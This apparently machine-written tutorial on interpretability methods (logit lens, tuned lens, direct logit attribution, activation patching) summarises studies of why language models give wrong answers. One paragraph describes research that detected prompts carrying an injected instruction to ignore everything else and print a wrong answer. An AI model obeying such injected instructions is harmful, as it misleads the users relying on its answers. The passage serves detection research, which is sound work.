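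Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and measured the share of prompts with a positive gap between "dog" and "cat". The shares after uniform and mixed labels first differed at layer 3, but both were close to 100% at layers 9 to 11. By layer 14 the share was 0% after uniform labels and 49% after mixed ones. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and that the upper layers then override it.

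The readings at layers 9 to 11 are weaker evidence that the middle layers hold the correct answer than they look. Every test item was a dog, so a lens that favoured "dog" over "cat" at those layers whatever the input would also score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for such a bias. That is true of the difference between the conditions, but the claim rests on the level both reach. The comparison run wasn't much of a success either, since the model chose "dog" only about half the time. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats after eight "dog" labels would test the claim directly. Halawi and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this bias. In a two-label task, they count an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above its median for the dataset, so a constant preference for one label cancels out.

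Swapping in attention outputs from the matched mixed-label run at five layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog". This separate evidence supports Liu's view that the labels take effect through these layers. Three of the five come before the collapse that the lens shows, so layers before the curve falls also matter.

### A late fall in letter counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, and LLaMA3.2-3B spread its answers nearly evenly.

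For each layer, Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the count from the residual stream. At the word's last token, the probes were over 80% accurate at most layers, including on words not seen in training. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, they stayed below 80%. Some of the information therefore doesn't reach that position in a form a linear classifier can use.

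For the lens readings, Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that each model got wrong and subtracted the probability of the correct answer from the probability of the model's answer. This difference has the opposite sign to the logit gap, so a higher value is worse for the correct answer. It was largest at the end of the network. They report that the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in LLaMA3.2-3B. The figures for Qwen are smaller when broken down by component, at 4 points for the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 for the final layer's attention heads and 8 for its MLP. In LLaMA, the final MLP accounts for nearly all of the effect, at about 7.5 points.

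Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer, but their measure can also rise while the logit gap stays constant. If the gap stays at −1 and the two counts together hold 2% of the probability in a middle layer, their probabilities differ by about 1 percentage point. If they hold all of it at the final layer, the difference is 46 points. Plotting the logit gap by layer would distinguish the two explanations. To judge activation swaps, Datta and colleagues do use a logit measure, the correct count's logit minus the average of two wrong ones. This average can also mislead. If the correct count has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have 6 and 2, the measure is +1 even though the model answers wrongly.

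The curves also come only from failures, where the wrong answer ends up ahead, so every curve has to finish above zero. Without matched cases where the model counts correctly, we can't tell whether the last layers do the same thing there. In the four-layer toy example, layer 4 lowers the gap in both runs.

### Where multiple-choice answers settle

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the depth at which a model settles on an answer. They gave four instruction-tuned models 100 four-option questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D and tracked the average rank of the letter the model eventually chose. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where this average improves most steeply. (The printed formula reverses the subtraction, but the text makes the meaning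 clear.) The table gives their results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

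For Qwen and Mistral, the layer was the same on all four datasets. For Llama and Granite, it changed only on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level set, from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested two of the models further. Offering three or five answer options did not change the layer in either model. Fine-tuning changed it only for Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved back to 18.

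"Decision" describes Qwen better than the other models. At Qwen's layer 25, the letter of its final answer already had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09, where 1 is the top. At Llama's layer 18, the average rank was 1.42 on one dataset and 1.97 on another, so a different letter often still ranked higher. On SuperGPQA, Llama was right on 41% of questions after the hard decision layer but on only 32% at the end. This drop may be partly noise, since there were only 100 questions, but it is consistent with Llama losing the right answer in its late layers.

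The ranking tracks the letter the model finally picks, right or wrong. A steep improvement therefore shows the depth at which letters become readable, whether or not the model answers correctly. It doesn't show why the model got a particular question wrong.

The jump may also mark something narrower than choosing an answer. The model has to identify the correct option and then produce the letter beside it. Accuracy near 25% before the jump shows that the lens can't recover the letter, but the model could already have identified the option's content. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that middle layers may favour other forms of the same choice, such as "b" or "second", which they did not count. Their test with Roman numerals fits this possibility. On QASC, a science dataset, Qwen's accuracy after layer 25 was only 57% with numerals, compared with 70% with letters, although its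 final accuracy was higher with numerals (77% against 72%). With numerals, more of the conversion from choice to symbol seems to happen after layer 25.

### What the lens can miss or misread

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers already represent answers in the directions that the unembedding uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a critical limitation. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then return gibberish. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to stay similar from layer to layer, but training doesn't require this.

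A flat early curve therefore doesn't show that the answer is absent. Suppose layer 5 writes the answer in a direction perpendicular to d, and an MLP at layer 20 reads that direction and writes the correct token's direction. The gap curve stays flat until layer 20 and then jumps. Even if the failing run goes wrong at layer 5, the two curves separate only at layer 20. The divergence layer is best read as the latest layer at which a difference that matters could have begun.

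The answer may also be at another position in the prompt. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The correct next word is "plasma", but the lens ranked it low at the final position until the last few layers, even though the model had to carry some representation of the word to copy it.

The lens fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no plausible predictions before layer 21.

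They also found that the lens systematically favours certain tokens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the probability of every token over a large sample of text and compared each layer's averages with those of the final layer. The KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final-layer averages of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens favours the wrong token by a constant amount at some layer, both runs' gaps shift equally, so the difference between them stays the same, but the crossing layer and the peak of either curve can still move.

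*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers because lens readings are often poorly calibrated in early ones. It treats the readings as a sign of what the state contains, not as causal evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

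### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' answer to these problems is to train a small correction for each layer, which they call a translator. Their tuned lens is

tuned(t, l) = u(t) · Norm(A(l) x(l) + b(l))

where A(l) is a matrix that converts layer l's coordinates into those of the final layer, and b(l) is a fixed vector that stands in for what the later layers add on average. The plain lens uses no conversion and sets b(l) to zero. They leave the model itself unchanged and train the translators on ordinary text, so that each layer's reading comes as close as possible to the model's final output, measured by KL divergence.

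The tuned lens was less biased and predicted the next token better than the plain lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tried. They then checked whether it relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they found the directions that most affected the lens and erased them one at a time from the residual stream. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They also used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, for which the plain lens doesn't work, and again found that accuracy peaked in a middle layer and fell by the end.

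Belrose and colleagues also tested whether manipulated prompts produce different curves from normal ones. They added an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. At every layer of Pythia 12B, they recorded the log-probability of each possible answer, or the difference between the two log-probabilities when there were only two answers. With the tuned lens, a detector trained only on normal prompts separated the manipulated ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but only moderately on the others. The plain lens did worse on most tasks. A simpler detector that used a single middle layer did about as well as the tuned lens, so detection did not require the full curve.

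Training the translators takes a moderate amount of computing. Belrose and colleagues train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. They have also published translators for common models. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the matrices contain about 540 million trained numbers. A translator trained on a base model also works reasonably well on its fine-tuned versions. When translators trained on LLaMA were used on Vicuna, a chat model built on it, they added at most 0.3 bits per byte of divergence.

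The tuned lens's bigger drawback is that its curve is harder to interpret. Every layer has its own matrix, so the step from one layer to the next combines what the layer wrote with the change of matrix. The steps therefore don't measure the layers' contributions, even with a fixed scale. Each translator is also trained to predict the model's final output. If states of a certain kind at layer 10 usually lead to a wrong answer at layer 30, the tuned lens can learn to put the wrong answer ahead at layer 10, before any layer has written it. The tuned lens may therefore place the divergence layer too early, while the plain lens may place it too late.

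The plain lens and the tuned lens can give very different readings. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model arrives at "worst" when completing a phrase built on "best". The plain lens showed the relevant components only at layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers looked like noise. The tuned lens showed them from layer 3. One component at layer 3 already promoted "worst", which could be anticipation of the final output. But one at layer 5 decoded to "opposite", a word the model did not go on to write, which is some evidence that the tuned lens also picks up intermediate steps.

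Many researchers still use the plain lens. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses it and discusses the choice among its limitations. Hu and colleagues ran both lenses on the models that already had translators and got similar results. If the two lenses give different divergence layers, it is safer to report both and treat the layers between them as candidates.

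## Dividing the gap among attention heads and MLP layers

The gap curve shows how much each layer changed the gap. But a layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, which can change the gap in opposite directions, so a layer that barely changes the gap overall may still contain a head that shifts it strongly toward the wrong answer. Direct logit attribution divides the final gap into one contribution per component. It uses activations from the same run as the gap curve, so it needs only a few more multiplications.

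### One contribution per component

The method works because the final residual stream is a sum. Let x(0) be the starting vector at the final position, a(l, h) the output of head h in layer l, and m(l) the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer, L, the stream is

x(L) = x(0) + sum of all a(l, h) + sum of all m(l)

As before, d is the difference between the two unembedding vectors with the learned scale multiplied in, and s(L) is the size of the final vector. The gap is d · x(L) / s(L), and putting the sum into this expression gives

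gap = d · x(0) / s(L) + sum of all d · a(l, h) / s(L) + sum of all d · m(l) / s(L)

A component with output c therefore contributes

contribution = d · c / s(L)

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which together with the starting vector give 157 terms. We can apply LayerNorm's mean subtraction to each component's output separately, and the terms still add up. The learned offset belongs to no component, but it cancels when we subtract one run from the other.

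The formula treats s(L) as a fixed number although every component affects it, which researchers call freezing the normalisation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derived what a contribution measures under this assumption. If we replace one component's output c with another vector c′, and keep the scale and every other component's output the same, the gap changes by d · (c′ − c) / s(L). If c′ is zero, the change is minus the contribution. So a contribution is the component's direct effect, the amount by which the gap would fall if we deleted its output at the very end, after every other component had computed its own. McGrath and colleagues worked with single logits, so they had to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary first, which is unnecessary for the gap.

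Most components also act indirectly, by changing what later components do. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where W is the unembedding, a is a head's output and R(a) is everything the model computes after it. An attribution table lists R(a) under the later components, so a head with a contribution near zero can still decide the answer. A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measured 45 components of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions, and the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. *InversionView* (2024) recommends the approach of Wang and colleagues, who first identified the heads that act directly on the output, then applied direct logit attribution only to those.

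### Subtracting the failing run

In the four-layer toy model, most of the difference between the runs arose in layer 3. Suppose this layer has a single head and the contributions are as follows.

| Component in layer 3 | Succeeding run | Failing run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | +1.4 | +0.1 | 1.3 |
| MLP | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Whole layer | +1.3 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

The head accounts for 1.3 of the 1.9 difference at this layer. The failing run alone would suggest that the MLP is at fault, since it lowers the gap by 0.7 while the head raises it slightly. The head's small contribution can be recognized as a failure only by comparison with a run in which it raises the gap substantially.

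The table doesn't show how much of the MLP's 0.6 originates in the MLP itself. The MLP runs after the head and its input includes the head's output, so it may have pushed the gap toward the wrong answer because the head had supplied nothing. In that case the head is responsible for more than 1.3.

As with the gap curves, the two runs need a common scale. If the final vector has size 4 in the succeeding run and 5 in the failing one, a head that writes the same vector in both, with d · c = 12, contributes 3.0 and 2.4 and seems to explain 0.6 of the difference. The solution is to use the succeeding run's scale for both and keep the rescaling as a row of its own:

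gap(succ) − gap(fail) = sum of all d · (c(succ) − c(fail)) / s(succ) + gap(fail) × (s(fail) / s(succ) − 1)

This is exact for models with RMSNorm. If the failing gap is −0.8, the last term is −0.8 × 0.25 = −0.2, so the rescaling has little effect overall, though it can distort single rows by much more. Using the failing run's scale instead would multiply every component's row by 0.8 and leave their ranking unchanged, but subtracting the two original tables, each with its own scale, can change it.

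### Error from the frozen scale

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much frozen contributions differ from exact ones. To get a head's exact direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final vector, renormalised the result and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They did this for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The frozen and exact effects differed on average by 49% of the average size of the exact effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

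Much of this error probably comes from measuring a single logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived how a logit changes when we remove a component's output and the scale falls from S to S′. If nothing else reacts, the formula amounts to

new value = (S / S′) × (old value − contribution)

Removing a head that promotes the right token usually shrinks the final scale, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the final scale shrank 91% of the time.

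Suppose a component contributes 0.5 and S / S′ is 1.02. Removing the component changes a logit of 15 to 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. This is a drop of 0.21, less than half of the 0.5 that the frozen calculation predicts. A gap of 2 becomes 1.5 × 1.02, or 1.53, a drop of 0.47. The error grows with the quantity we divide up, and a gap between two close competitors is usually much smaller than either logit, an advantage that large gaps don't have.

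The exact effect is easy to calculate from the final vector and the component's output, so it is worth checking for the largest rows. But exact effects don't add up to the gap, so researchers keep the frozen version for the full table. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) includes a similar check on individual neurons, in which only their direct paths to the output change. The pattern was the same, but the magnitudes differed. Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, with a small loss in accuracy. Frozen and exact effects then agreed perfectly. But the fine-tuned model may not make the mistake that a researcher wants to explain in the original.

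A frozen scale also hides the effect of confidence neurons. These neurons in the last MLP layer write unusually long vectors that affect all logits almost equally, so they contribute almost nothing to any gap directly. But their output makes the final vector longer, which shrinks every gap. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages worsened its predictions, but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. Under RMSNorm, such a neuron can't reverse the sign of the gap by itself, but it can shrink a large gap to almost zero.

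### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output is itself a sum, with one term for each token it attends to. If α(j) is the weight the head gives to position j, and w(j) is the vector it would add to the stream if it attended only to that position, then

contribution from position j = α(j) × d · w(j) / s(L)

Attention weights give only the first factor. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is the name Yuki. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0, because what it writes is unrelated to "Yuki". Another head gives the same words a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

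They tested whether the second factor matters in practice by ranking heads by how much they raised the right answer's logit from the relevant sentence, compared with the rest of the text, and then disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B. The model's score for matching the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they ranked heads by attention weight alone and changed nothing else, it fell to 0.148. But in Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads with the highest attention scores lowered the score further (to 0.118) than disabling the 20 with the highest contributions (to 0.369). The contribution ranking and a ranking by activation patching also shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. The contribution ranking found a group of heads that mattered together, but this does not show that they were the individual heads that matter most.

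Two variants of the formula need care. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) prints it with the normalisation applied to each head's output separately. Taken literally, this divides by the size of that output, so the terms no longer add up to the logit. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, leave the normalisation out. They study conflicts such as a system prompt that demands English and a user who demands French. For each head, they total the contributions from each instruction and select the heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the token the model was about to write. Because they don't subtract the contribution to a second token, a head that raises "Je" and "I" equally can still look like a cause of the French answer.

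Assigning contributions to words is harder than assigning them to positions. By the middle layers, the stream at a given position contains information from many earlier tokens, so a head that attends to the position of one word may be picking up information from another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a method called ALTI-Logit. The method estimates what share of the stream at each position comes from each input token, with the shares adding up to 1, and divides that position's contribution among the tokens in the same proportions. Suppose the streams at two positions raise the logit of "time" by 10 and 4, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

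The main example is "A report about the Impressionists", after which GPT-2 small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit gap of 3.1. The plural noun next to the verb could suggest "have", but ALTI-Logit attributed the preference for "has" mainly to "report", the subject, which determines the verb form. Methods based on gradients, or on deleting words one at a time, did not pick out "report". Across several grammatical test sets, ALTI-Logit agreed with the grammar more often than those methods did. It did about as well as the same method without the correction for mixing, and better where the deciding word was far from the verb.

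The method describes only part of the gap because it assigns no source tokens to the output of the MLP layers. It also approximates the mixing in each layer as a simple weighted average.

Ferrando and colleagues also compared right and wrong predictions in GPT-2 XL. The deciding words pushed less towards the grammatical form when the model was wrong, and the researchers conclude that a marginal push makes failure much more likely. Sorting predictions by outcome would produce some of this difference anyway. Testing whether failures start at the deciding word would require checking whether its push fell by more than its ordinary variation predicts.

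### Splitting an MLP layer by neuron

An MLP layer's contribution divides in the same way among its neurons. If neuron i has the fixed vector v(i) and activation k(i), its contribution is

contribution = k(i) × d · v(i) / s(L)

For a given pair of answer tokens, d · v(i) is the same in both runs, so once we put the runs on the same scale, a neuron's contribution differs between them only if its activation does. Ferrando and colleagues found a few neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 that consistently favoured the grammatical answer. One raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those", and a third favoured singular verbs after singular subjects.

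The same formula works for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of fewer, more readable directions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong one. A feature can be more active on questions the model gets wrong and still point towards neither answer. Such a feature predicts errors but doesn't directly push the model towards them, and activations alone would not distinguish it from a feature that does.

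### When a model writes a forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, applied direct logit attribution to a model's failures to avoid a forbidden word. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran every prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word and counted a failure when the model's top-scoring answer still contained it. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

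Failures were much more common when the model already strongly favoured the word. When Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, the model broke the ban in 5% of samples if the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% if it was at least 0.8. Rana therefore compared failures only with successes in the same band of baseline probability. Pairs of unrelated prompts need this kind of matching. In the top band, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. In the bottom band, it raised the probability by 0.41 in the 62 failures. Over all bands, the reduction was 0.63 smaller in failures. Rana points out that some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since a case counts as a failure only if the word is probable under the ban.

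With the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero up to layer 21 in all groups, and the groups separated in layers 22 to 27. In the top band without the ban, the word's final probability was 0.94 for the prompts that would fail with the ban and 0.93 for those that would succeed, so the prompts were well matched, at least on average. With the ban, it was 0.86 for the failures and 0.22 for the successes.

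The table gives the contributions of the last layer to the forbidden word's logit in that band, with the ban in place.

| Component of layer 27 | Successes | Failures | Failures minus successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP layer | +9.7 | +12.4 | +2.8 |
| Attention heads | −1.2 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The MLP layer pushed towards the forbidden word in both successes and failures, but more strongly in failures. Attention pushed against the word in both, but more weakly in failures. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups. Rana concludes that in most failures, the suppression never takes hold in the final layers.

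These figures have the opposite sign to the logit gap because the forbidden word is the wrong answer. Rana tracked the forbidden word's logit without subtracting a permitted word's logit, so permitted words may also have received part of the extra 2.8. Subtracting the logit of the best permitted word would show how much. Sorting by outcome may also exaggerate the MLP layer's role if its contribution varies more from prompt to prompt than the attention heads' contribution does.

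Rana then tested the late layers by activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. Rana copied the residual stream at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, it raised the probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26, and by 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Replacing only a layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

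Replacing the stream after layer 27, the last layer, gives back the answer that the model produces without the ban. The 0.38 for that layer is therefore the ban's average effect in those successes, and it would be the same wherever the effect arose. Even when the stream after layer 25 came from the run without the ban, the last two layers were enough to remove at least 0.31 of the 0.38. In successes, then, most of the ban's effect seems to arise in layers 26 and 27, a narrower range than the lens suggests.

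The result for failures is not typical of failures in general, because the patched sample gives more weight to the rarer failures where naming the word made it more likely. The 250 prompts were spread evenly over the five bands, so only about a fifth of the patched failures came from the top band, compared with 70% of all failures. In the top band, the ban still lowered the word's probability a little.

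The study also shows why a signature of failure has to be measured in successes too. Rana compared how much attention the final position paid to the forbidden word inside the instruction and to the words "Do not". The forbidden word received more in 90% of failures, which would fit the idea that naming a word primes the model to say it, but it also received more in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain the failures. Version 1 of the paper sorted failures into types without measuring how often their signatures occurred among successes. It also contained technical errors, including a second normalisation at the last layer of the logit lens, and Rana reran every experiment for the current version. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so this signature distinguishes the two better, although the difference also partly reflects how Rana defined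 a failure.

### Contributions that later components erase

A component's contribution is the amount it wrote towards the right answer, even if later components removed it. If a head adds 1 to the gap and a later head reads that output and writes its negative, the table has a row of +1 and a row of −1, and the first head looks important although none of its output reaches the logits. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream by cancelling earlier outputs like this. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with vectors of 512 numbers.

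The projection ratio, (a · b) / (b · b), measures how much of a component's output b is still present in a vector a. It is 1 if the output is fully there, 0 if none of it is left, and negative if a points the other way. For head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to nearly 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed 90.7% of its output in the median case.

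The directions could match by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues checked whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that these heads copy from and changed nothing else in the model. The share of L0H2's output still in the stream after the heads of layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the removal depends on what L0H2 wrote.

The erasure also shows up in the attribution. Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two tokens at each position of 30 text samples and measured L0H2's contribution to the logit gap between them. They compared this with the erasing heads' contribution, counting only the part of those heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution.

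Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts for which direct logit attribution gives a misleading answer. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits and L0H2 appears to push for "bottom". They replaced the input to L0H2 with unrelated text 300 times. Its contribution stayed practically the same, whereas a head that worked out the answer from the cupboard sentence should have lost its contribution. L0H2's output happens to line up with "bottom" regardless of the text. They also replaced the input to the head with the largest contribution on each of the four prompts, and those contributions changed drastically, as expected.

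Comparing paired runs prevents this mistake, because a contribution that is the same on any text cancels in the subtraction. But the differences can still be misleading when later components erase what earlier ones write. Suppose a head contributes +1.0 in the succeeding run and 0 in the failing one, and later heads erase nine-tenths of whatever it writes. The table of differences has +1.0 for the head and −0.9 for the heads that erase its output, so a reader who starts at the top of the list will blame a head whose net contribution is only 0.1. Adding each component's row to the rows of the components that erase its output gives the right total. Even then, an erased output can matter, since components in between may have used it before it was erased.

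Janiak and colleagues recommend testing over varied prompts, particularly prompts with different correct answers, because spurious contributions then tend to cancel in the average. If every prompt has the same two answer tokens, such as "+" and "−", the set has to include cases where each one is right. If "+" is always right, a head that always favours "+" will have a positive average over any number of prompts. Janiak and colleagues also recommend using activation patching alongside attribution, because it measures indirect effects too. The projection ratio is another easy check. If most of a suspect head's output has gone from the stream by the last layer, its row in the table isn't a reliable measure of its effect on the gap.

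Their evidence comes from one head in one very small model. Later work suggests that erasure is widespread, though nobody has measured what share of contributions it affects. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's own top token. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these MLP layers lowered it less when the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer that had been promoting the token, as we would expect if the MLP layers were responding to that output.

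Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour in single neurons. They replaced the output of a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. The neuron that compensated most had usually pushed against the right token before the replacement and pushed against it less afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always pushed towards the right token, so a table with one row per MLP layer would not have shown the erasure. The neurons involved also change from prompt to prompt. No neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of those tokens, so a list of erasing neurons from one set of prompts can't simply be reused on another.

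## Swapping activations between the succeeding and the failing run

The attribution table for the toy model doesn't show how much of the layer 3 MLP's push towards the wrong answer was a response to the head before it. Activation patching can test this because it changes one component's output and lets the later components recompute theirs.

### Copying one activation

To test the layer 3 head, the researcher takes these steps:

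1. Run the succeeding prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the failing prompt and measure its gap.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. Every later component computes as usual from the changed residual stream.
4. Measure the new gap between the same two tokens.

Recovery is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

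recovery = (gap(patched) − gap(fail)) / (gap(succ) − gap(fail))

In the toy model, the gap is +2.5 in the succeeding run and −0.8 in the failing one. If the patched run ends at +0.9, the recovery is (0.9 + 0.8) / (2.5 + 0.8), or 52%. A patch that leaves the gap at −0.8 scores 0%, and one that raises it to +2.5 scores 100%. The recovery is negative if the patch lowers the gap below −0.8, and exceeds 100% if the patch raises it above +2.5.

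The answer changes when the gap crosses zero, and the recovery needed to reach zero differs from pair to pair. In the toy model, 24% is enough. If the succeeding and failing runs had gaps of +0.3 and −3.0, the difference would still be 3.3, but the patch would have to recover 91% of it. Counting restored answers is therefore not the same as measuring recovery.

Averaging recovery over many pairs can also mislead, because a pair whose runs barely differ can dominate the average. Suppose a patch adds 0.5 to the gap in each of two pairs, and the gap differs between the runs by 3.3 in one pair and 0.1 in the other. The recoveries are 15% and 500%, which average to 258%. Dividing the summed gains by the summed differences gives 1.0 / 3.4, or 29%, which describes the patch much better.

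Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or neurons. Copying the stream at every position of a layer is uninformative because the later layers then receive only the succeeding run's activations, so recovery is always 100%. If the prompts differ in one word, copying the stream at that word recovers nearly everything in the earliest layers, and copying it at the final position recovers everything after the last layer. The useful result is the depth at which recovery shifts from the changed word to the final position. Every patch needs its own run, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at 15 positions takes 2,160 runs per pair of prompts. For large models, researchers often use a fast approximation called attribution patching to choose which patches to run in full.

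### Why the direction of the copy matters

Copying an activation from the succeeding run into the failing one, called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the right answer back. Copying from the failing run into the succeeding one, called noising, tests whether the activation is necessary for the right answer. The effect of noising is measured as the drop in the logit gap divided by the difference between the two runs' gaps, (gap(succ) − gap(patched)) / (gap(succ) − gap(fail)).

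Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with three components, A, B and C. Only C writes to the logits, and it depends on A and B. Suppose A and B both work in the succeeding run and both fail in the failing run.

| What C needs | Copy A into the failing run | Copy A into the succeeding run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both A and B | Nothing changes | The right answer is lost |
| Either A or B | The right answer returns | Nothing changes |

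A matters in both rows, but copying in each direction fails to detect this in one row. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, which is wrong when C needs both inputs and the researcher has restored only one. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. If C needs both A and B, and B works in both runs while A fails in one, then copying A in either direction changes the answer.

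The other example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The comparison run uses a prompt of random words. Copying the head's output, the neuron's output or either word's embedding from the random run into the good one breaks the answer. When activations are copied from the good run into the random one, only the neuron's output restores the answer, because it already reflects the good run's earlier computation.

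Swapping in a late component's activation can restore much of the logit gap even if the error began earlier, because the component may work correctly but have received bad input. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, but that tracing it to the weights it came from requires a separate method. To find where an error began, the researcher has to keep looking for earlier activations that restore the gap.

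Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ very little, because a small difference narrows down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished explanation, they recommend using varied prompts and running the reverse test, which means replacing the activations everywhere outside the suspected components and checking that the model's behavior doesn't change.

### Path patching

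When the researcher copies the layer 3 head's output, every later component can respond, so the move from −0.8 to +0.9 mixes the head's own contribution with the reactions of others. Path patching separates them by letting only one chosen receiver see the change. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their study of GPT-2 small. Applied to the toy model, it works as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every component.
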